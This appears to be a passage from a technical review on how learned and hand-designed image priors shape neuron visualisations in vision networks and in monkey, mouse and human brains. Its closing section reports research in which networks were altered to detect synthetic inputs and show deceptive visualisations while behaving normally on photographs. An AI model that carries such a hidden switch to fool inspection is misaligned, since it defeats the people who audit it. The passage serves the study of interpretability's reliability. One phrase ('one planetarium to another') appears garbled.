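Nguyen and colleagues reply that the autoencoder behaves as if it had trained with noise. In the noise test mentioned earlier, the noise ranged from 1% to 40% of the average fc6 activation, and the generator's images held up well to about 20%. An autoencoder that reduces differences between inputs in this way is called contractive, and they suggest several reasons why this one might be: the generator and encoder trained separately, fc6 represents the whole image more than its details, and the adversarial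 loss may lead the generator to draw similar images from many different codes.

There is some theory behind the reply. Alain and Bengio showed that training with a little noise is nearly the same as training without noise but with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to the input:

average of ‖R(x) − x‖² + σ² · ‖∂R/∂x‖²

Minimising this also recovers the score as σ becomes small. A contractive autoencoder can therefore provide a prior without ever receiving noisy inputs.

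But the result applies to a network that balances contraction against accurate reconstruction of the data. Contraction alone isn't enough, because a function that halves every code is also contractive, and it amounts to L2 decay, which pulls codes towards zero regardless of where the real ones lie. The robustness test shows that the autoencoder removes noise near real codes, but not where it sends a code that is far from all of them, which is when a search most needs a prior.

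Another reason for doubt is that the noiseless joint model keeps moving from one planetarium to another. With almost no noise, a search that takes small steps up a fixed log density should reach a peak and stay there. Either the runs were too short to reach a peak, the steps are too large to settle, or the corrections aren't the gradient of any single density. Alain and Bengio point out that a trained autoencoder's corrections often aren't the gradient of any density, because they lack the symmetry that a gradient requires. Their DAEs worked better when they didn't enforce that symmetry.

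The prior on codes is therefore best understood as a learned correction that works well in practice and was motivated by a probability model. In *Updating the generator in PPGN-h with gradients flowing through the encoder*, Pakdaman (2018) tried to supply part of what the noiseless model lacks by adding discriminators that learn to distinguish the codes of real images from those of generated ones. Pakdaman found the approach workable, but tested it only on MNIST's handwritten digits.

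### More variety for a single neuron

The extra variety is most useful for neurons in the middle layers, which may respond to several things. Nguyen and colleagues ran the noiseless joint model on a neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. The images it generated included human faces from different angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. A search that always returned the same face would miss the houses, which are a likely source of false positives.

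For a text-detecting neuron in the same layer, they ran ten searches of 200 steps each, discarded every image below 97% probability, and displayed a random 400 of the rest. The probability came from a softmax across the layer's channels at one position. The filter removes failed images, so the display shows the range of images the model can find but not how often it finds them.

The learned prior also doesn't fully prevent fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, the search sometimes found pictures that people couldn't recognise but that scored highly for the requested caption. The search also often failed on "people" and "giraffe", which were not among the categories in the generator's training set. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradients for different words may conflict, that the captioning network is easy to fool,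 and that gradients weaken as they pass back through so many layers.

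## How do diffusion models compare with hand-designed limits?

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels instead of one. In the closest comparison with a hand-designed limit, diffusion took about a fifth of the time to produce images for models of monkey neurons, and other models of the same neurons responded about 20% more strongly to those images. Both methods fixed the norm of the image, and several other diffusion methods also include a simple limit. Experiments on living neurons have succeeded with simple limits and with learned priors, but they did not compare the two on the same cells.

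### One denoiser for many noise levels

The DAEs in the earlier experiments each trained at one noise level, and no single level works both close to the data and far from it. A diffusion model trains at every level, from faint noise to almost pure static, and receives the noise level σ as a second input. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, write the denoiser's output as

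D(x, σ) = x + σ² · ∂log p_σ(x)/∂x

The link between denoising and the score is the same as for a DAE, but with a separate blurred density p_σ for each σ. To generate an image, the sampler starts from random noise, moves part of the way towards the denoiser's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

In the earlier example, half the data lay around −10 and half around 10. A DAE trained with σ = 1 has practically never received a value like 60, so its correction there could be anything. At σ = 30, a value of 60 is ordinary, and the best guess is 5.9, which lies between the two clusters but closer to the upper one. When the sampler has reached σ = 5 and the value is 12, the best guess is 10.1, which is in the upper cluster.

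The training goal is also flawed because a flexible enough denoiser would reach the lowest loss by memorising its training images, as Yun and colleagues note. Using that denoiser as a prior would limit the search to those images. With enough data, real diffusion models generate new images because of biases in their architecture and training.

### Adding the neuron's gradient

Guidance adds the target's gradient to the score at each denoising step. *Synthetic Scientific Image Generation with VAE, GAN, and Diffusion Model Architectures* gives the usual form for a class y:

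∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + s · ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t and s is the guidance weight. This is nearly the sampler of Nguyen and colleagues, with s corresponding to ε2/ε1, but the noise level falls during the run.

A classifier trained on clean photographs gives unreliable gradients for an image that is mostly noise. The original version of guidance therefore used a separate classifier trained on noisy images. That works for generating pictures, but a researcher who wants to understand an existing network can't replace it with another one. Retraining a model of an animal's neurons would also require new recordings, made while the animal views noisy images.

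Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, avoid retraining by giving the target network an estimate of the finished picture. Their diffusion model mixes image and noise in the proportions

x_t = √q · x + √(1 − q) · n

where n is Gaussian noise and q falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The model predicts the noise, n̂, and solving for x gives the estimate

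x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − q) · n̂)/√q

The neuron's activation for x̂ then supplies the gradient. Early estimates are poor because they average over many possible pictures. In the two-cluster example, the estimate of 5.9 lies where there is almost no data. The equivalent in an image is a blur that the target network was never trained to classify.

The gradient also passes back through the denoiser, which changes it. Suppose photographs follow the correlated Gaussian from earlier, with variance 100 in the low-frequency part and 1 in the high-frequency part. At noise level σ, the denoiser multiplies a part with variance v by v/(v + σ²). The neuron with weight 1 on the low frequencies and 3 on the high ones then pushes the image as follows:

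| Noise level σ | Push on low frequencies | Push on high frequencies | Stronger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | Low, 17 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.50 | High, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.97 | High, 3 to 1 |

Guidance therefore builds broad shapes first, but near the end the neuron's high-frequency gradient comes through almost unfiltered. A perfect denoiser would limit it, since the best image under this prior has the parts 100 and 3 in the same ratio whatever the guidance weight. A trained denoiser is less reliable because it learned to remove Gaussian noise, not patterns that a neuron's gradient has built up over many steps. A large guidance weight can add such patterns faster than the denoiser removes them, which can produce an adversarial image despite the learned prior.

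### Clipping inside the sampler

Strong guidance can also push pixel values out of range. Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model that Google researchers published in 2022, handles this with range clipping. Its guidance comes from a caption instead of a neuron. At each step, it exaggerates the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the caption. The training images have pixel values between −1 and 1, but a large guidance weight can push the estimate of the clean image well outside that range. The next step then starts from an input unlike the training data, and the error grows from step to step.

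Static thresholding clips the estimated clean image to [−1, 1] at every sampling step. Imagen's developers found it essential at large guidance weights, because without it the sampler could produce blank images. With even stronger guidance, the images were still oversaturated and lacked detail. To address this, dynamic thresholding sets m to a high percentile of the estimate's absolute pixel values. If m is greater than 1, it clips the estimate to [−m, m] and divides the result by m.

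If four pixels have values 0.2, −0.6, 1.5 and 3, and m = 2, static thresholding gives 0.2, −0.6, 1 and 1, so the two brightest pixels become identical. Dynamic thresholding gives 0.1, −0.3, 0.75 and 1, which keeps them distinct but lowers contrast everywhere. It combines range clipping with rescaling the whole image, which Erhan and colleagues used to fix the norm. Imagen's developers reported that it produced more realistic pictures, especially at very large guidance weights.

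Clipping has the same purpose in diffusion models as in DGN-AM, where it kept the generator's code within a range the generator had learned to handle. A diffusion model needs clipping at every step because each step's output becomes the next step's input.

### Diffusion against a fixed norm

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared their method with gradient ascent on two models of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque's visual system. Both are trained networks that predict how strongly each of 1,244 recorded neurons responds to a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. The Gaussian model reads features from a robust ResNet50 at a fixed position for each neuron. Its name refers to how it learns that position, not to a Gaussian prior. The attention model learns all its features from the recordings and can read from different positions in different images. It predicted the neurons' responses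 12% better than the Gaussian model did.

For each of 90 neurons, gradient ascent took 1,000 steps on the pixels with a blurred gradient. The guided diffusion run took 100 steps for the Gaussian model and 50 for the attention model, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each step it changed the predicted noise to

n̂ − g · u

where u is the neuron's gradient scaled to length 1 and g is 10 for the Gaussian model and 5 for the attention model. (The paper defines the energy, which the sampler lowers, as the activation itself. With the signs in its equations, it has to be minus the activation.) The diffusion model works on 256 by 256 colour images, so each estimate was shrunk and turned grey before it reached the neuron.

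Both methods fixed the L2 norm of the final image at 25, an average size of 0.25 per pixel. Without a common norm, a method could do better just by producing more contrast. Each method also kept the best of three runs.

| Images made for | Tested on | Gradient ascent | Diffusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Separately trained Gaussian models | 11.43 | 11.76 | +3%, not significant |
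| Gaussian model | Attention models | 5.51 | 6.53 | +19% |
| Attention model | Separately trained attention models | 7.59 | 10.56 | +39% |
| Attention model | Gaussian models | 4.42 | 5.50 | +24% |

Generating an image took 46 seconds on average with diffusion and 219 seconds with gradient ascent. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues estimate that an earlier V4 project, which used about 1.25 years of computing on a single graphics card, would have taken about a quarter of a year with diffusion. Speed matters in such experiments because electrodes can't record from the same neurons indefinitely and the neurons' preferences can drift.

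The learned prior helped most for the attention model. It added almost nothing for the Gaussian model when the images were tested on the same kind of model. The Gaussian model's features come from a robust network, whose gradients already look more natural, so this result fits the earlier finding that a limit on the norm can be enough for a robust network.

All four rows measure transfer, because even the models of the same kind were separately trained copies. The table therefore doesn't show which method excites the original model more. Gradient ascent has the best chance of exploiting quirks that other models lack when it is tested on that original model. The methods also differ in more than the prior, since diffusion adds random noise and produces a larger image, which loses some fine detail when it is shrunk for the neuron. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried other settings for gradient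 ascent and found no major differences, but they did not test it on a 256 by 256 image. Every response in the table is a model's prediction rather than a recording from a monkey.

The weight g also controls how natural the image looks. A second experiment on 150 neurons used weights of 1, 2, 5 and 10, with the norm fixed at 50. Larger weights raised the predicted response but let the diffusion model determine less of the image.

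Fixed norms remain common in this field, even in studies that don't use a generator. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* scales about 1.5 million photographs and rendered scenes to a norm of 12 for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 40 for V4. It then searches them for images that excite or suppress model neurons. These norms match the usual contrast of natural images and avoid saturation.

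### DiG-IN: optimising the start of the process

Guidance changes the denoising at every step. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) leaves the steps unchanged and optimises their inputs. It uses Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the final image depends only on the starting noise and on two sets of numbers that steer each step, one derived from a text prompt and one from an empty prompt. The search adjusts all of these to maximise the neuron's activation on the final image.

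The whole diffusion process then plays the role of the generator G in DGN-AM, and its inputs play the role of the code. The target network receives only finished pictures, so noisy inputs are no longer a problem. However, each gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Storing the intermediate results from all the steps would take too much memory, so the algorithm recomputes them as needed.

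For neurons in the last layer before the classes, Augustin and colleagues use training photographs to choose the starting prompt. They take the photographs that activate the neuron most, have a second model list the objects in them, and have Stable Diffusion draw each object. The search starts from the object whose images have the highest average activation. They visualised four neurons in a large classifier that all respond to some kind of water. The images made for each neuron activated it at 12.66 to 18.21 on average, while none of the other three averaged above 2.67 on those images. The method can therefore distinguish neurons that the label "water" would group together. But the starting prompts already contained much of the subject, so the result doesn't show that the search would find it from noise.

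They also altered real photographs to show which background features a neuron responds to. Alongside the diffusion model, they used an L2 penalty centred on the original photograph instead of on grey, and applied it only to the main object. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising the activation of neuron 870 of a ResNet50 added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. Raising the activation of neuron 565 in photographs of prairie chickens added dry grass.

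The comparison with an earlier method, which searches over pixels, shows what the realism costs. Augustin and colleagues give two examples for each neuron. The numbers in brackets are the classifier's confidence in the crab or the prairie chicken:

| Neuron | Original photograph | Pixel search | DiG-IN, raised | DiG-IN, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | 2.24 (0.93) | 9.76 (0.00) | 5.74 (0.99) | 0.02 (0.04) |
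| 870 | 1.31 (0.86) | 10.06 (0.00) | 3.10 (0.95) | 0.17 (0.16) |
| 565 | 3.23 (0.87) | 14.07 (0.62) | 5.88 (0.97) | 0.08 (0.01) |
| 565 | 3.28 (0.57) | 14.51 (0.80) | 6.78 (0.80) | 0.32 (0.00) |

The pixel search raised the neuron's activation further than DiG-IN did in all four cases, but mostly with artificial patterns. For the crab, it also destroyed the classifier's confidence in the class. DiG-IN's images are easier to interpret and show the background feature changing the classification. Part of the gap in activation comes from the penalty that protects the object, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the diffusion prior.

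A realistic picture could still contain a hidden adversarial pattern. Augustin and colleagues checked for this in a related experiment that searched for images that CLIP and an ordinary classifier label differently. The search produced waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". They then found real photographs of the same things, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them, which an adversarial pattern created by the search could not explain.

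### Vis-Lens: no search for each image

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid optimising each image. Their method, Vis-Lens, trains a variational autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of photographs and the response r that each photograph produced in the target. The target is usually a region of the human brain, scanned while people viewed the photographs.

An ordinary variational autoencoder pulls every code towards the same standard Gaussian. Vis-Lens has two centres, one for photographs with a positive response and one for the rest, and pulls each code towards its centre with a Gaussian of width

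|λ/(r + δ)|

where λ is a chosen constant and δ only prevents division by zero. If λ = 1, a photograph with a response of 2 gets a width of 0.5, and one with a response of 0.1 gets a width of about 10. Strong responses therefore end up close to a centre, while weak ones can lie almost anywhere. In the earlier notation, the model learns something closer to p(h|r) than to p(h), so the prior already includes the target's preferences.

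To make a new image, Vis-Lens encodes a photograph as z and moves the code part of the way to a centre μ:

z′ = α · μ + (1 − α) · z

A decoder turns z′ into a CLIP embedding, from which Stable Diffusion generates the image. With α = 1, every photograph would lead to the same code, so strengthening the effect makes the images less varied.

The baseline, BrainACTIV, also uses a diffusion model. It fits a linear model from CLIP embeddings to responses and moves each embedding along that single direction, forwards to raise the response and backwards to lower it. A separate network predicted the responses to both methods' images, in standard deviations:

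| Brain region | Raise: Vis-Lens | Raise: BrainACTIV | Lower: Vis-Lens | Lower: BrainACTIV | FID: Vis-Lens | FID: BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE2p | 0.242 | 0.207 | −0.136 | +0.149 | 172.71 | 225.77 |
| IP0 | 0.498 | 0.463 | −0.699 | +0.186 | 173.34 | 213.17 |
| IP1 | 0.153 | 0.044 | −0.073 | +0.092 | 178.01 | 200.14 |
| OFA (faces) | 1.052 | 1.155 | −0.660 | +0.213 | 173.66 | 216.15 |
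| FFA (faces) | 0.891 | 0.976 | −0.580 | −0.484 | 153.70 | 256.44 |
| EBA (bodies) | 0.963 | 1.160 | −0.810 | −0.669 | 137.33 | 188.59 |
| OPA (places) | 0.699 | 0.699 | −0.824 | −0.172 | 166.01 | 225.37 |

Vis-Lens was better than BrainACTIV at lowering responses in every region, and its images were closer to photographs. BrainACTIV was better at raising responses, which is the task in activation maximisation, in the face and body regions. It often raised responses it was meant to lower, which may be because the opposite of a "face" direction need not lead to any ordinary picture.

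Training took about 6.5 hours on one graphics card, and generating 2,000 images took about 70 minutes, or 2.1 seconds each. Each new target needs its own training, so the time saved depends on how many images a researcher wants. The total time, including training, would fall below that of a search taking 46 seconds per image after roughly 530 images of one target, ignoring differences in hardware.

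Zhao and colleagues also raised the activation of single units in two artificial networks more than BrainACTIV did, but they report only a handful of examples. They did not compare Vis-Lens with a limit on the norm or any other hand-designed prior.

Other recent work on the human brain still searches for each image. *NeuroVolve* (2025) optimises an embedding until a model predicts the desired brain response, then passes the embedding to a frozen diffusion model. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) guides the denoising steps, generates 200 images for each group of regions and displays the five with the highest predicted response. The content of those images matches earlier findings about the regions, though picking the top five of 200 would raise the predicted response even without guidance.

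### Simple limits in living neurons

Recording from an animal can show whether an optimised image excites the real neuron or only exploits a flaw in the model. The usual procedure is the inception loop, in which researchers record neurons' responses to photographs, train a network to predict those responses, optimise images on the network, and show the images to the same neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* recently used this procedure to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same.

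Neuroscientists introduced the method in 2019 with V1 neurons in five mice, using only hand-designed limits. For 150 neurons in each mouse, they ran gradient ascent from noise. They blurred both the gradient and the image, reducing the image blur as the search went on. They also averaged the gradient over four separately trained networks, which cancels some of the patterns peculiar to a single network. Before showing the images, they gave them all the same average brightness and contrast, which also fixes the norm.

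The predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.68. In one mouse, the researchers compared the optimised images with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Neurons that preferred the optimised image | Significant in favour | Significant against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best striped patch (the textbook stimulus for V1) | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 photographs, cropped to the same area and contrast | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
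| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images had corners, curves and checkerboards, and the best cropped photographs often looked much like them. So in V1 a few simple limits were enough to find patterns that real neurons respond to and that also occur in nature. But V1 neurons respond to small, fairly simple patterns, so this is an easy case for a prior that doesn't model objects.

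V4 is a harder test. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) optimised images for V4 sites in macaques, using total variation to keep the images smooth. The images pushed the chosen sites' firing above naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also control several sites independently to some extent, though they say the method is not yet perfect.

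### Learned priors in living neurons

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019) used no model of the neuron. The researchers showed generated images to a macaque, scored each image by the measured firing rate, and used an evolutionary algorithm to produce new codes for the generator. The resulting images made neurons fire more than large numbers of natural images did. Researchers can't compute a gradient through a living neuron, and searching over pixels by trial and error would take far too long, so this experiment needed the generator to reduce the number of values to search as well as to make the images more natural.

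The generator, which turns fc6 codes into images, was the one used in DGN-AM. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that it suits this purpose because codes unlike any in its training may produce contours, spots and textures that don't form an object. Nguyen and colleagues clipped codes to avoid such images, but the images are useful when a neuron responds to a texture or a curve.

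These experiments can't rank the priors. They used different species, brain areas, recording methods and comparison images, and each tested one approach.

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compared two learned priors, the fc6 generator and BigGAN, on the same neurons. BigGAN produces lifelike images of whole objects, which are much closer to ImageNet photographs than fc6's images are (an FID of 10 compared with 197). In each of 154 sessions with two macaques, the researchers ran both searches at once and mixed the images, so that changes in the animal's attention or the recording affected both equally. A search counted as successful if the firing rate ended significantly above its starting level.

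| Area | fc6 generator succeeded | BigGAN succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT (a later area, involved in recognising objects) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's first images excited neurons more than the fc6 generator's did in all three areas, but in V1 and V4 the fc6 generator overtook it within a few rounds. Where both searches succeeded, the final response in V4 averaged 0.90 of the session's maximum for the fc6 generator and 0.78 for BigGAN. In PIT both reached 0.82, but BigGAN took about 18 rounds instead of 22.

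The more realistic prior was therefore worse for the earlier areas and ended up no better for PIT. The generators also differ in architecture, training and code length (4,096 values for the fc6 generator and 256 for BigGAN), so realism may not be the cause. However, a general difficulty in searching BigGAN's codes would not explain why it caught up in PIT. The experiment had no hand-designed prior, so it doesn't show whether either generator beats total variation or a fixed norm.

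In PIT, BigGAN and the fc6 generator often produced different pictures with a similar detail in the same place. For one neuron, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and the fc6 generator produced a jumble of colours with an orange-red patch in the same position. The fc6 images produced the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the BigGAN images did from about 110 milliseconds. Averaging over the whole response hid this difference.

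Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on artificial networks, with both evolution and gradient ascent. The fc6 generator reached higher activations in every layer they tested, including the final layer that classifies objects, although its advantage shrank in the deeper layers.

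## Does the image show what the neuron prefers or what the prior prefers?

Every visualisation depends on both the neuron and the prior, and a learned prior makes the two hard to separate. A generator trained on photographs may add detail that the neuron ignores, or be unable to produce an unnatural pattern that the neuron responds to. A weak prior has the opposite problem of revealing responses that never occur on real images. In tests by its developers, the DGN-AM generator still reproduced several oddities of the networks under study. The main experiments with people used hand-designed priors, so they do not show how well a learned prior helps someone predict how a neuron will respond.

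### Added detail and hidden patterns

The two-pixel example shows how a prior can add detail. Suppose a neuron responds only to the first pixel, so w = (1, 0). Under the isotropic Gaussian with variance 50.5, the best image is (50.5, 0), which correctly leaves the second pixel blank. Under the correlated Gaussian, the best image, Σw, is (50.5, 49.5). The neuron still ignores the second pixel, but that pixel is now almost as bright as the first because the two nearly always match in photographs.

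The same prior can hide a neuron's preference. For the earlier neuron with weight 1 on the low-frequency part and 3 on the high-frequency part, it gave an image with parts 100 and 3, in which the fine stripes had almost disappeared. Across photographs with this distribution, the low-frequency part accounts for 100/109, or about 92%, of the variance in the neuron's activation. If both parts varied equally, the high-frequency part would account for 90%. The smooth image is therefore more useful to a researcher who wants to know how the neuron behaves on photographs, but the striped image better shows how someone could fool it.

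In this example, a researcher who knows Σ can remove the prior's contribution by multiplying the image by Σ⁻¹, which gives back w. A deep network and a generator have no such simple inverse. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the neuron's contribution from the prior's, so they designed MACO to work without a generative model. Görgün and colleagues make the same objection to GANs and autoencoders. They see diffusion models as a promising route to photorealism, but only if further research can keep the models' own artefacts out of the images.

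Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 survey that "a powerful image prior may incur a higher risk of producing misleading visualizations". They add that they had investigated this and were surprised to find that the DGN-AM generator could produce a wide range of unrealistic images.

### Cut-up, recoloured and blurred photographs

To investigate this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture on 2,000 classes each. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half were altered copies of them. For one network's copies, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters. For another's, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green (BRG), and for the last network's, they blurred the photographs. They then used the same generator as before to visualise each network's neurons for both sets of classes.

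Images optimised for neurons trained on ordinary photographs often showed coherent, sharp objects in natural colours, while those for neurons trained on altered photographs showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. Both kinds of neuron were in the same network and the images came from the same generator, so the prior can't explain the difference.

So a learned prior doesn't always turn the neuron's preference into a natural picture, but the test was easy. Training each network to tell, for example, a blurred bird from a sharp one pushed its neurons to respond strongly to the alteration. A neuron in an ordinary network may have only a slight preference for something odd, and the prior could outweigh it. The alterations were also easy to see, whereas the generator may not be able to produce the faint patterns in adversarial examples. Finally, the experiment tested whether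 the generator could leave out natural detail when the neuron responded more strongly to something else. It didn't test whether the generator adds detail that has no effect on the neuron's response.

The images also became less blurry as the network's accuracy rose over the first 200,000 training steps. The image for "swimming trunks" at first showed people against a blue ocean, and the trunks appeared only at around 300,000 steps. Networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet, which reached validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, gave recognisable images, but worse ones than a network with 57.4% accuracy. But within one network, even the classes with the lowest accuracy gave clear images, so a clear image doesn't mean that the network classifies that class well.

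### Whole objects and odd angles

For some classes, DGN-AM produces a canonical image, meaning one that shows the whole object in its usual pose. For others, it produces patches of fur, or a school bus at the edge of the frame. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether the generator was failing on these classes or the neurons had learned from varied photographs.

They took five classes whose visualisations were not canonical and moved the canonical photographs of each into a new class. They then added altered copies until every class had about 1,300 images, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The images optimised for the new classes' neurons were canonical, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows. The images for the original five classes, which kept the remaining photographs, were much the same as before.

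They also counted how many of the original training photographs were canonical:

| Visualisation not canonical | Canonical photographs | Visualisation often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling (a finch) | 49% |

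The percentages support the explanation that the odd images reflect varied training photographs, although "cup" and "joystick" have nearly the same percentage and only one of them gives an odd image. The retraining experiment shows that the generator can draw these objects whole. It is weaker evidence about ordinary neurons, because 2% of 1,300 photographs is only 26, and the network may have learned those few school buses unusually closely.

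A generator could also mislead by copying photographs it had memorised. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared each synthetic image with the closest training photographs of the same class, measuring closeness both in pixels and in the activations of eight encoder layers.

### Where the generator falls short

The generator's images got worse the more the target network's architecture differed from CaffeNet's. Yet GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are accurate classifiers, with the right class among their top five guesses 88.9% and 93.3% of the time. Someone comparing the three networks' images could wrongly conclude that ResNet-50 had learned less about the shapes of objects. The 2019 survey lists such comparisons as an open problem, because a prior may favour one network or dataset and different architectures often need different search settings.

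DGN-AM also produced poor images of human and animal faces. For most of the middle-layer neurons that Nguyen and colleagues compared, its colours and textures looked more realistic than those from an earlier method based on total variation and average images, but faces were the exception. A poor image of a face may therefore reflect the generator rather than the neuron, and repeating the optimisation with a hand-designed prior would be a useful check.

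### The missing bird

A visualisation is most convincing when it leads to a prediction that holds on real images. When Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches and trees but no birds. The generator can draw birds, so its limits probably don't explain their absence.

They then gave the network a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which it captioned correctly. When they removed the bird with image-editing software, the caption still mentioned one. The network had apparently learned to associate branches with birds so strongly that a branch alone was enough. The published example is a single edited photograph, but it confirms the error without relying on the generator.

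A similar check worked for a network that classifies activities in videos. The synthesised videos jumped between unrelated frames, which suggested that the network ignored the order of events. Shuffling the frames of real videos did not substantially change its classifications.

These cases partly address the 2019 warning, since the learned prior led to correct conclusions about real inputs, but they don't show how often such conclusions would be wrong. A detail that nobody has checked on a real image could still come from the generator.

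### What people learn from the images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well visualisations help people predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In each trial of the main experiment, a participant saw nine images that excited a channel strongly and nine that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The example images were either synthetic images or real photographs.

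The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations did not give significantly better results than random ones.

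The two test images were also photographs, which might seem unfair to the optimised images. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to describe how a network behaves on natural images. They also chose extreme examples as test images to make the task as easy as possible, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to everyday performance.

One argument for synthetic images is that they help to isolate the cause of a response, as in the example of the lawn mower on grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 online participants and two of the researchers. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered a square in a different place in each. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as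 little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more.

| Example images | Correct in Borowski and colleagues | Correct in Zimmermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to chance (50%) | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs, or other alternatives in the second study | 92% | 66% to 67% |

The alternatives in the second study were photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and all helped about equally. Simply choosing the copy with the main object left uncovered, which requires no example images, was right 63% of the time. The researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so the participants' carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

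The square had a fixed size, so it could not always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered. Results varied widely between channels, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Even so, the study found no evidence that synthetic images reveal the causes of activation better than photographs do.

Both studies used the prior from *Feature Visualization*, with Fourier coordinates and random transformations. The later tests of MACO and VITAL found improvements over that method, but neither test included a generator or a diffusion model. The more lifelike images from a learned prior might be easier to match to photographs, which would help in the first task. They might also bring back the irrelevant surroundings that synthetic images are supposed to remove, which would matter more in the second task.

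### Do synthetic and real images take the same path?

A possible reason for the weak results is that the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on an ordinary InceptionV1 with visualisations of its class neurons, again using the prior from *Feature Visualization*. They used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activated each layer, then rescaled it so that, on average, two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0.

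In roughly the first two thirds of the network, a visualisation scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of its own class, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Photographs from a dataset with no ImageNet classes were still more similar to others of their own class through most of the network, so an ordinary change of subject matter can't explain the result.

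We should expect some difference, because photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, which a good visualisation of an aeroplane neuron might leave out. The comparison also includes the position of each activation, so an image with several scattered cat faces would match a photograph of one cat poorly. But scores near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects are harder to explain this way. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to explore ideas rather than confirm them.

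Learned priors would probably score higher, because their images share more of the colours and textures of photographs, but the experiment did not include any. Results from VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, hint at this. Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations just before ResNet50's class layer for five breeds of dog. VITAL's images landed among the photographs of the right breed, while the Fourier images gathered at a single point far from all the photographs. DeepInversion's images also landed in the right groups, although people would struggle to see a dog in them.

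A visualisation could score highly on the test by Geirhos and colleagues and still misrepresent what the neuron prefers. They give the example of a neuron that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the neuron detects cows. This is the mistake that a learned prior is most likely to cause.

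### Networks altered to mislead

The same researchers showed that someone with access to a network can deliberately make its visualisations misleading. In one experiment, they added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and units that switch behaviour according to the result. A neuron could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they changed the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

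Another method added units that are inactive on photographs but become active at the higher activations that synthetic images produce. It gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. A version of it also worked on a ResNet-50 made robust by adversarial training.

Researchers have since also altered visualisations without changing a network's normal behaviour. Photographs are not a complete safeguard either, because Geirhos and colleagues cite research that changed which photographs excite a neuron most without affecting its synthetic images.

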